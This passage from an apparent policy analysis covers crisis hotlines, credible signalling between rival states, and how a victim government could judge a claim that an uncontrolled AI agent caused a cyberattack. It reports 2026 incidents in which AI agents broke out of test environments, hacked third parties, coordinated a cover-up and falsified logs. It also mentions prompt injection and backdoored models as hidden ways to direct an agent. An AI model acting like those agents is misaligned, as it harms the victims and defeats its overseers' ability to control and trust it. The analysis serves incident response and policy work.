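The model assumes that a Torrin that ordered the attack wants Halvia to estimate its responsibility at 0.9 rather than 0. If Torrin wanted the lowest possible estimate whether or not it ordered the attack, it would always send whichever message produced that estimate, and Halvia would ignore its messages. The lecture compares this to job interviews, where a firm learns nothing by asking applicants whether they are good workers.

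James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks states on the brink of war are mostly in the applicants' position. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why leaders who would both lose by fighting don't tell each other how strong or determined they are. In his model, one state can announce what it would fight for, and another then decides how much to take from it. If tough announcements led the second state to take less, the first would make the toughest announcement available, whatever its real intentions. So an announcement that carries no penalty for bluffing doesn't change the risk of war. Likewise, if Halvia retaliated less after a denial, Torrin would deny responsibility whether or not it was responsible.

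Which account fits depends on what Torrin has done. If its own software has escaped, Torrin may need Halvia to take its instructions for stopping the program seriously, as somebody in Pyongyang might have needed victims to do during WannaCry. It can hardly give those instructions while claiming never to have seen the program, so Crawford and Sobel's partial honesty is plausible. If Torrin attacked on purpose, it has no such need, and Fearon's account is probably better. Halvia doesn't know which account applies when it calls, because it is calling to find out what Torrin has done.

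Fearon's historical cases show that rivals may disbelieve true statements as well as false ones. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

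In 1904 Japanese leaders thought they had an even chance of beating Russia if they attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost sure that Russia would win. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and might have won concessions by sharing its assessment. Fearon argues that it could not share it, because the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim and a detailed explanation would have given away Japan's plan. Torrin could face the same problem if it were innocent. Its best evidence might come from spying on the real attacker's computers, and it could not tell Halvia this without risking that access.

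### Paying to be believed

The usual solution is a costly signal, an action too costly for a dishonest government but not for an honest one. Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that such signals separate the resolved from the unresolved, who are unlikely to bear the cost. Fearon's later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending something now that cannot be recovered whatever happens next, such as the cost of mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing at home to break.

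To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that avoiding a counter-attack is worth 10 to Torrin. If it let Halvia's experts into the six servers that morning, an innocent Torrin would lose 4, in privacy and embarrassment, and a guilty Torrin would lose 15, because the experts would find proof. The innocent government would open the servers and the guilty one would refuse, so Halvia could tell them apart. The signal fails if an innocent Torrin has secrets of its own on the servers, as Iran did on the ones that Turla used, because it might then lose 12 by opening them and would also refuse.

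Most of the signals Fearon lists, such as building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances, show that a state is willing to fight. He points out that they often work because they create a real danger of war. Torrin needs to show the opposite, so different sacrifices would be useful, such as shutting down infrastructure it would rather keep, suspending its own intrusions into Halvia, or recalling ships.

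Hotlines are badly suited to tying hands, because what leaders say on them is private. If Torrin's prime minister denies involvement on television and the denial turns out to be false, her voters may punish her, but they won't hear a denial she makes on the defence link. She still has good reasons to keep the conversation private. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites work by Kurizaki showing that states make threats in private to avoid arousing the public in the country they are threatening. Halvia's ministers would also find it easier to back down from an accusation that the public had not heard. Because a private denial is less convincing, Torrin might do best to make its denial in public and use the hotline for details.

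### What regular use would change

Sartori argues in *The Might of the Pen* (2003) that states can make cheap talk credible if they expect to keep dealing with each other. She models diplomacy as an endlessly repeated game in which a reputation for honesty lets a state communicate when it matters, and a state caught bluffing finds it harder for a while to communicate and to get what it wants. Fearon accepts in a footnote that reputations can help if similar situations recur often enough.

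These theories differ on whether weekly use by technicians would make a cyber channel more credible in a crisis. In Crawford and Sobel's model, repeated use alone does not help, because Torrin's bias on each occasion limits how many different messages it can credibly send. Weekly exchanges about ordinary malware would be detailed, since neither government gains by misleading the other about a criminal's server, but a crisis call on the same line would still be vague. Sartori's theory is more hopeful, because honest answers about small incidents would make Torrin more credible in a large one.

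Costly signals don't accumulate in the same way, since a government has to make a new sacrifice for each one. Routine may also make them easier to send and therefore less informative. If the two governments agreed on a standard procedure for handing over server logs, a guilty Torrin could prepare a set in advance that hid its involvement.

In simplified form, Sartori's argument is that a lie is worthwhile only if *G*, what Torrin gains from it, is greater than *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that Halvia exposes the lie and *V* is the value to Torrin of being believed in future. If *V* is 10 and *p* is 30 percent, the expected loss from lying is 3. Torrin will answer honestly about a botnet when lying would gain it only 1, but it will lie if its military needs the ports closed for one more day and that day is worth 20. Years of honest answers would not prevent this lie and, if anything,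 would make it more effective, because Halvia would have learned to trust the line.

### Using a channel to deceive

At least one false assurance sent over a real hotline is documented. On 28 December 1979, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter used the Washington–Moscow teletype line to demand their withdrawal, and Leonid Brezhnev's reply reached the White House early the next day (UPI, 1979). The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had approved the text, which survives as *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (CPSU Politburo, 1979). The Wilson Center, which archives the document, summarises it as saying that Moscow wanted to preserve détente and had sent troops at the Afghan leadership's request, under the UN Charter's article on self-defence.

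A U.S. State Department history records that Soviet forces had killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, in his palace. Politburo documents described by the National Security Archive show that Moscow had feared he was about to side with the Americans. Washington did not believe Moscow's explanation. Carter's message, reproduced by Alpha History, had already rejected it, because Soviet officials had given the American ambassador the same story on 27 December. Carter called it false in a speech on 4 January, which Informed Comment (2009) reprints. He could be so sure partly because the Soviet Union could not easily hide 50,000 troops.

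A more skilful government could use a channel in at least four ways.

**Stalling.** A guilty Torrin could promise a full answer in two hours and use the time to finish the operation. The best-known parallel is the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, before the hotline existed. In early September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, that Moscow would put no offensive missiles on the island. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. American aircraft had photographed the missile sites four days earlier. Dobrynin later wrote that Moscow had not told him about the missiles, so he believed the assurance he gave. The engineer who answers Halvia's call at 02:30 could also pass on a false assurance without knowing it.

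According to Fearon, Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, similarly pretended to support a British proposal for a peace conference in July 1914. Fearon thinks this may be partly why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

No government is publicly known to have used a crisis channel to buy time for a cyberattack. The nearest case is the 2016 exchange, in which Moscow denied involvement while its military intelligence officers were still sending malicious emails to Florida, but there is no evidence that the denial was meant to delay anything. The risk still matters because a victim that waits for an answer gives a guilty rival that much more time. If Halvia cuts its links to Torrin at 03:00, Torrin would gain much less by stalling.

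**Finding out what the victim knows.** Halvia's first message lists six servers. If the attackers have eight, Torrin learns that two are still safe to use. In October 1962 Kennedy avoided this mistake by not telling Gromyko about the photographs, because he had not decided how to respond and did not want Moscow to know that he had found the missiles in Cuba.

Halvia could turn the problem to its advantage by telling Torrin about only four of the six servers and watching the other two. If all six go offline, Torrin may already have known about the other two, or it may be innocent and have found them in the hosting company's customer records. Halvia would have to ask how Torrin found them, and in the meantime it would have left two hostile servers running. There is no public example of a government probing the victim of a cyber incident over a crisis channel, but a victim might never notice.

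A government can falsely claim that a deliberate act was an accident. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Washington said it had lost a weather research aircraft whose pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen and might have strayed over the border. Nikita Khrushchev had deliberately concealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. When he revealed this, the American story was exposed as false, and a summit in Paris collapsed later that month. Washington made its claim in public, not over a crisis channel.

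There is no publicly proven case of a government using a crisis channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. But inventing an accident would be much easier with software than with an aircraft, because the government would not have to produce a pilot. Blaming an AI agent that had acted outside its operators' control would be especially convenient.

**Feeding false leads.** Torrin could send Halvia genuine-looking logs that point to a third country. Attackers have planted false clues in malware, as Russian military intelligence did at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but there is no public case of a government sending another forged technical evidence over a crisis channel. This would be risky because the victim can keep a forged log and examine it for years, unlike a denial made by telephone.

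### Three reasons for trust, and where they run out

Rivals share a large interest in not fighting a war by mistake, which should reduce *b*. Trager cites Crawford and Sobel for the general point that closer interests allow more precise messages. If Torrin's bias fell from 0.1 to just under 1/40, the two governments would have five credible messages to choose from instead of two.

This works well for statements that make both governments safer if they are believed, such as "our navy has no new orders" or "this command stops the program", but badly for statements about who is responsible. If Torrin is guilty and fears war with Halvia, it has more reason to want Halvia to think it innocent, so the fear that makes it careful with its ships can also make it less truthful about the servers. A government that has already decided on war and is using the cyberattack to prepare for it has no common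 interest to appeal to.

A state that expects to use a channel for many years has reason to be honest on it, because its lies may be exposed. But exposure often takes months, and by then the state may already have what it wanted from lying.

The punishment for lying is also milder than Sartori's theory suggests, at least between governments that have no one else to talk to. Days after catching the Soviet leadership lying about Cuba, Kennedy accepted Khrushchev's written promise to remove the missiles. He could do so because American aircraft could watch them leave. Four years after the Afghan exchange, an American defence secretary still called the Moscow line invaluable. The threat of losing credibility is weaker still when the victim may blame the wrong government. If Kuwait had blamed Iran for Turla's use of stolen Iranian tools, Iran would have lost credibility by truthfully denying it.

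Karson and Koh's preference for technical content rests on a distinction that economists also make. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A file fingerprint is close to verifiable disclosure, because Halvia can compare it with the file on its own machines in seconds. Halvia can also test an instruction for stopping the malware on one infected computer before relying on it. Such messages are useful even from a government that Halvia thinks is guilty, and they are the best argument for giving technicians their own line.

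Halvia can check the technical facts in a message without learning what its ministers most want to know. Torrin might send six correct addresses, a correct fingerprint and the name of the customer who rented the servers, but leave out that the customer works for Torrin's army. Technicians who talk every week know what a normal reply contains, so they can more easily notice when something is missing. In a first and only exchange, Halvia has nothing to compare the reply with, so it should use the technical details to protect its ports but give them very little weight when deciding whom to blame.

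## Incidents blamed on uncontrolled AI agents

Torrin could tell Halvia that an AI agent attacked the ports without orders. In 2026 several AI companies made the same claim about real intrusions. They had little reason to invent the claim, which made their products look dangerous, and outside investigators have supported it in the best-documented case. These incidents show how long an honest operator needs to find out what its agents did, and how long the news takes to reach the victim's government.

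### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a system it believed was isolated. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, concluded the next day that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives the dates of the detection and the two announcements.

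OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from an OpenAI talk at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

So for nine days the operator did not know what it had done. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and Beijing had asked Washington about it on 17 July, American officials could sincerely have said they knew of no such operation. OpenAI could also have sincerely, but wrongly, denied involvement, unless the question prompted it to check its own systems.

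The explanation then kept changing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to a test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with CrowdStrike and the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research.

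On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published one of 91 pages. Some 1,200 agents communicated on secret message boards, where they planned the attack and a cover-up, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Nearly 700 of them took part. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company also traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

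OpenAI's statement of 21 July was true but incomplete, and the company needed another 36 days to give a full account. A suspicious rival that received two such accounts from a government might well conclude that the sender had lied in the first. A government admitting an accident should therefore say early on that it expects its account to change.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

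The second case involved two friendly countries and a less serious intrusion, and it took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice.

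Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released in Parliament. The access happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

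The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June, which makes the delay 84 days, or 83 when counted in a single time zone. Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) quotes his complaint that the notice was "an email sent to just the public mailbox". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that staff checked this inbox once a day, and the released documents support this. The address was meant for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity team found OpenAI's message during a "daily sweep" at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

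| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim learns of the intrusion | By 16 July (day 5) | 11 September (day 84) |
| Operator learns that its agents did it | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| Operator notifies the victim | About 20 July (day 9) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 16 July (day 5) | 24 September (day 97) |

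OpenAI did not know about the Medicare intrusion for the first 54 of the 97 days, and for the next 29 it knew but had not told Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the intrusion.

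Australia accounted for the remaining 14 days. Technicians began testing OpenAI's report after the weekend, on 14 September, confirmed the weakness the next day, and rated the incident as low in impact. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, that afternoon and took the portal offline half an hour later. The national cyber security coordinator and the offices of the prime minister and his deputy learned of the incident on 19 September. In the correspondence, a member of Gallagher's staff worried on 18 September that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and Services Australia's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything unless both sides consented.

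None of the messages in Information Age's timeline came from the US government. OpenAI emailed an agency, which passed the news up to its ministers over nine days. OpenAI could not have used the UN directory of contacts, which is open only to states. It also presented the email as a report of a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would after finding a flaw. Because OpenAI's own software had already exploited the flaw, the company should have telephoned someone more senior.

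### How the other cases came out

Anthropic disclosed four incidents itself and Meta disclosed one, according to The Nation. OpenAI's other cases were mostly made public by outsiders. Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company then acknowledged it. Outside researchers reported that agents had put about 2,000 malicious packages on RubyGems, a library of shared code. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had been there and called their actions benign. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters, mentions that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. Companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months late, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

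Officials can wrongly blame an AI for an ordinary fault. In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligent AI of causing a run of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Investigators and the companies have pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

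### Three things "our AI did it" can mean

The claim that an AI agent acted without control may be true, as it seems to have been in these cases. It may also be meant to hide the fact that someone ordered the action, though no government is publicly known to have tried this. Or the people making the claim may not know whether it is true.

The operator may not know that its agents caused an incident. This is the least familiar possibility and probably the most common in the first days. A large operator cannot watch everything its agents do. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has run agents two billion times and that one run in 100 million breaks into another organization's network. The company has caused 20 intrusions, but until it searches its records, it can truthfully say that it knows of none.

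Even an operator that finds the right run may not know whether somebody ordered what the agent did. An employee could have disguised an attack as a test. An outsider could have hidden instructions in a web page or file that the agent read while it worked, so that the agent followed an order the operator never gave. A developer could also have trained the model to behave differently when it meets a particular target, in which case the written instructions for that run would look harmless.

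An operator can truthfully deny ordering an AI agent's actions even if it had plenty of warning, so it matters exactly what the operator denies. OpenAI said that its models took actions in Australia that it had not foreseen, according to bzh.life. That is a stronger claim than that nobody ordered the actions, but a weaker one than that nobody could have prevented them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the Hugging Face intrusion, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

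### Evidence that could tell an accident from an order

| Evidence | Would suggest an accident | Would suggest an order | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A harmless task that does not mention the victim | A task that names the victim or its industry | The operator, and the model's provider if that is a different company |
| Set-up | The agent had its usual safeguards and access | Somebody removed safeguards or supplied the victim's addresses shortly beforehand | The operator |
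| Run logs | The agent turned to the victim partway through another task | A person approved the main steps | The operator, though the victim has its own record of the same events |
| Targets | Scattered and of little value, including the operator's own systems | A few that matter to the operator's government | The victims, each of which sees only its own case |
| After shutdown | The activity stops everywhere and the operator reports other incidents | The activity resumes from elsewhere, or somebody uses what the agent took | The victims and the operator |

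The instructions are good evidence of an accident in the Medicare case, because research on medical spending does not require breaking into anything. They are weaker evidence in the Hugging Face case, where the agents had been assigned to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and were working with reduced safeguards. A government that wanted an excuse for an attack would copy the second case. It could give a lightly restrained agent internet access and tell it to look for weaknesses in port software, and the log would contain no order to attack Halvia.

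AI agents leave far better records than human hackers do. OpenAI's agents wrote tens of thousands of messages to one another, and investigators learned from them what the agents had been trying to do. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic could see that people had approved the main steps. A log without such approvals would support a claim that an agent had acted without human control. But agents can also tamper with records. Reuters reported that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. An honest government could therefore hand over false logs without knowing it. The victim's own records are the best check on them. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked, so two separate investigations had found the same detail, which a forger would have had to guess.

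The most persuasive evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case were uncontrolled may be that they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which nobody would plausibly have ordered. The other victims also suggest this, since no strategic plan would include a German wiki and a page of Australian health statistics. If Torrin's agent had also locked up a warehouse in Torrin, Halvia should count that in Torrin's favour, though a careful planner could arrange one such loss. Carreira's observation that the agent was cautious and not destructive is much weaker evidence, because a spy would behave the same way.

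OpenAI gave METR and Redwood enough access to produce a report that was more detailed than its own and fairly damaging to the company, which makes the basic claim much easier to believe. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but not May and June, when the behaviour began and OpenAI missed the warning signs, so the report is better evidence of what the agents did than of what the company knew beforehand. A rival government would also want to choose its own investigators, and Beijing is unlikely to accept two American organisations.

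**Behaviour after shutdown.** The operator's conduct over the following weeks is better evidence of an accident than the shutdown. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its old records and found the Medicare intrusion, which had not hurt the company because nobody had noticed it. An operator using an accident as cover would have no reason to look for other intrusions. Halvia cannot use this kind of evidence before dawn, but it could use it before deciding on sanctions.

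### Why a government may have none of this

The operator holds nearly all the information in the table. If the operator is a company, its government may know as little as the victim. When Australia's technicians opened the email on 11 September, OpenAI had the instructions, the logs and the results of its own review, while the Australian government had only the email. The US government could not have settled the matter from its own files either, unless OpenAI had sent it that information.

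The United States had not announced mandatory reporting of such incidents by mid-November 2026. Members of President Trump's AI task force met that month to discuss standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each have to require their companies to report incidents before the two governments could notify each other.

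Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of 15 November 2026 (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*) that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction" because it would let the Chinese and American governments communicate in cases like the OpenAI intrusions. But if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

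The 2026 record suggests that he is right to worry, and that the difficulty starts before the call. An assurance needs somebody who knows the facts, and nobody knew them for nine days in one case and up to 54 in the other. On the first day, Washington could have said only that the government had ordered nothing and was asking the companies. That limited assurance is still worth sending because it is true and tells the victim who is looking. It would be worth more if the government could compel the companies to search their records that night.

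A victim can also shorten the search by sharing details of the incident. OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs without knowing what to look for, but Halvia can give Torrin six server addresses and the exact minute when each port failed. A company in Torrin would then have to check only the agents running at 02:10.

### What the law says about agents nobody ordered

Lawyers usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles do not mention AI, and no international court appears to have applied them to an AI agent. Since an agent is not a legal person, a court would probably treat it as equipment and ask who was running it.

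If a state organ ran the agent, the state has a weak defence in saying that it gave no order. Under the articles, a state is responsible for its officials and soldiers even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and the same reasoning seems to extend to a program that a military unit released. The state could plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. But that plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A state whose army removed an agent's safeguards for an exercise would have difficulty with the plea for both reasons.

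If a private company ran the agent, the state is responsible for the agent's actions only under the usual test of instruction, direction or control. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives a private party lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. So if a ministry in Torrin hired a security firm to test the ministry's own network and the firm's agent strayed into Halvia's ports, the attack would probably not be attributable to Torrin. It could be if ministry staff were effectively running the test.

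A government can also become responsible for an attack after it happens. The International Court of Justice held that Iran did so when its leaders endorsed the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Torrin would run the same risk if its leaders celebrated the attack on the ports. If its intelligence service kept using the access that a runaway agent had opened, that would be a new and deliberate act by a state organ.

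Responsibility also requires a broken obligation, and whether the incident was an accident may matter here even if soldiers ran the agent. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs concerns coercion, which is hard to do by mistake. The duty not to let others use one's territory for harmful acts depends on knowledge, as in the case of the mines off Albania. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, but it is much harder to say when, if at all, the United States knew. Governments therefore benefit from not asking, since one that never requires its companies to report accidents will seldom know about them in time to owe anybody a warning.

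### Accepting or rejecting the claim

Governments have reason to fear that every attacker will use the excuse "our AI did it" if victims accept it, but also that rejecting it could let an accident start a conflict. The American and Chinese experts in Baptista and Chen's report worry mainly about accidents starting a conflict.

How convincing the claim must be depends on what the victim plans to do. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is false, *A* the harm from accepting a false claim and *R* the harm from rejecting a true one. Rejecting the claim is better on average only if *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *R*, which means *q* must be greater than *R*/(*A* + *R*).

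Suppose that letting a guilty Torrin off would do Halvia 10 units of harm, through lost deterrence and further attacks. Knocking out servers in an innocent Torrin might do 40, because Torrin could retaliate. Halvia should then reject the claim only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the claim is false. If the planned response is to expel diplomats, and doing so unjustly would do only 5 units of harm, the threshold falls to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify expelling diplomats and not a counter-attack.

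*q* also depends on how victims responded to earlier claims. In the public record of 2026, accidents are common and there is no known case of the excuse being used to hide an ordered operation, which favours the claimant. But those accidents involved companies whose agents strayed into targets of little strategic value, so they are much weaker evidence about four ports failing during a naval exercise. If governments found that the excuse worked, some would plan to use it, and the record would become a less reliable guide each time a victim accepted the claim.

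One way to limit the abuse is to decide what the operator owes separately from whether it intended the harm. Halvia could refrain from retaliating on the assumption that nobody in Torrin gave an order, but still insist that Torrin stop the agent, hand over the instructions and logs, and pay for the damage. If Torrin was guilty, it would avoid retaliation but still have to pay and produce records that might expose it. This would not deter a government that badly needed the ports closed for a day, since it would be willing to pay for the damaged scheduling systems afterwards.

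If the terms are too harsh, honest operators will keep quiet. OpenAI took 29 days to tell a friendly government about an intrusion, even though it had found no evidence that its agent had reached personal records. A company that expected to pay for damage to a port, or a government that expected sanctions, would be tempted to wait longer and hope that nobody noticed. So the penalty for hiding an accident has to be clearly heavier than for reporting one, and the victim has to find out about enough hidden accidents for the difference to matter. In 2026, reporters and independent researchers did much of the work of uncovering them.

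In its 05:15 message, Torrin might say that a private firm's agent had escaped and that the firm had shut it down. Halvia could cancel the counter-attack and ask that morning for the firm's instructions and logs, to check them against its own records. It should put off decisions on compensation or sanctions until it knows whether the firm has found other victims.

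## The US–China AI incident channel: triggers, contacts and rules

Torrin's claim that a private firm's agent escaped would be easier to handle if Halvia and Torrin had already agreed how to report such incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government has published one sentence about it, and by early December there was no public sign that it was working.

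### The September texts

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Karson and Koh. On 20 September, just before Xi's return visit, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the discussion did not cover US chip export controls.

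The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) shortly before midnight on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, using the American wording as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

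| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
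| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The main difference is the name, "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, though most people in the field use it for systems far more capable than any human. A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* points out that this neither confirms nor denies Trump's account. The difference in wording probably matters little while both governments mean the same technology, but whoever drafts the channel's rules will have to define the term or avoid it.

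According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The ministry listed this in a separate paragraph from the AI channel. If both are put in place, an incident involving a military AI system could fall under either.

### What has happened since

Bessent described the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November, calling it a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. "Serious" implies a threshold, but he did not define it in his reported remarks.

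Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The report does not mention the incident channel. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, which both governments put in writing, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

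VOA had expected the next round of the dialogue around the Shenzhen summit. If officials held it, they do not seem to have published any results.

A US Commerce Department rule took effect on the day the leaders met. It covers overseas data centres that remotely sell large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. On 1 December the department told some operators already selling such services to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Nobody has publicly linked this rule to the incident channel. But in 2014 Beijing suspended the cybersecurity working group in protest at the US indictment of Chinese hackers, so the winter will be an early test of whether the two governments can keep the channel out of their technology dispute.

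The two governments have not published a definition of an incident, the names of the offices at each end, a deadline for replies, or a procedure for companies to report to their own governments. They may have settled some of this privately. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Outside researchers have nevertheless proposed answers to most of the open questions.

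### What should trigger a message

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

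These thresholds would produce different channels. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese agency, Triolo's trigger would have required a message, but Chan's would not. Karson and Koh's definition would also have excluded the intrusion, because it endangered nobody's life or property and required no large-scale response. An attack on four ports would meet all three thresholds, but only if somebody knew that an AI agent was behind it.

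A low threshold for using the channel gives staff regular practice but makes them more likely to start ignoring alerts. To avoid this trade-off, Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework that sets when and how officials use the channel. It builds on a distinction the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. For a common vocabulary, they point to existing classifications of AI incidents, including those from the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People mostly use such classifications to study incidents afterwards, so a duty officer would need something much shorter.

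### Who would sit at each end

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. CAISI already has agreements with the large American companies to evaluate models before release. The State Department runs the American risk reduction centre, and the new office could copy its structure, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI.

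On the Chinese side, they prefer that the foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration, or possibly that the Cyberspace Administration lead. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they advise that it take part in its state capacity. A likely Chinese counterpart is Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, coordinates the ministry's work on AI and co-chaired China's AI talks with Britain.

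Earlier US–China talks on AI suggest that the two governments could staff the new channel with mismatched officials. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while agencies including the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration played supporting roles on the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Washington treated the talks as specialised risk management, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the wider relationship. If both governments staff the new channel the same way, an American engineer with technical details to share could reach a Chinese diplomat instead of another engineer.

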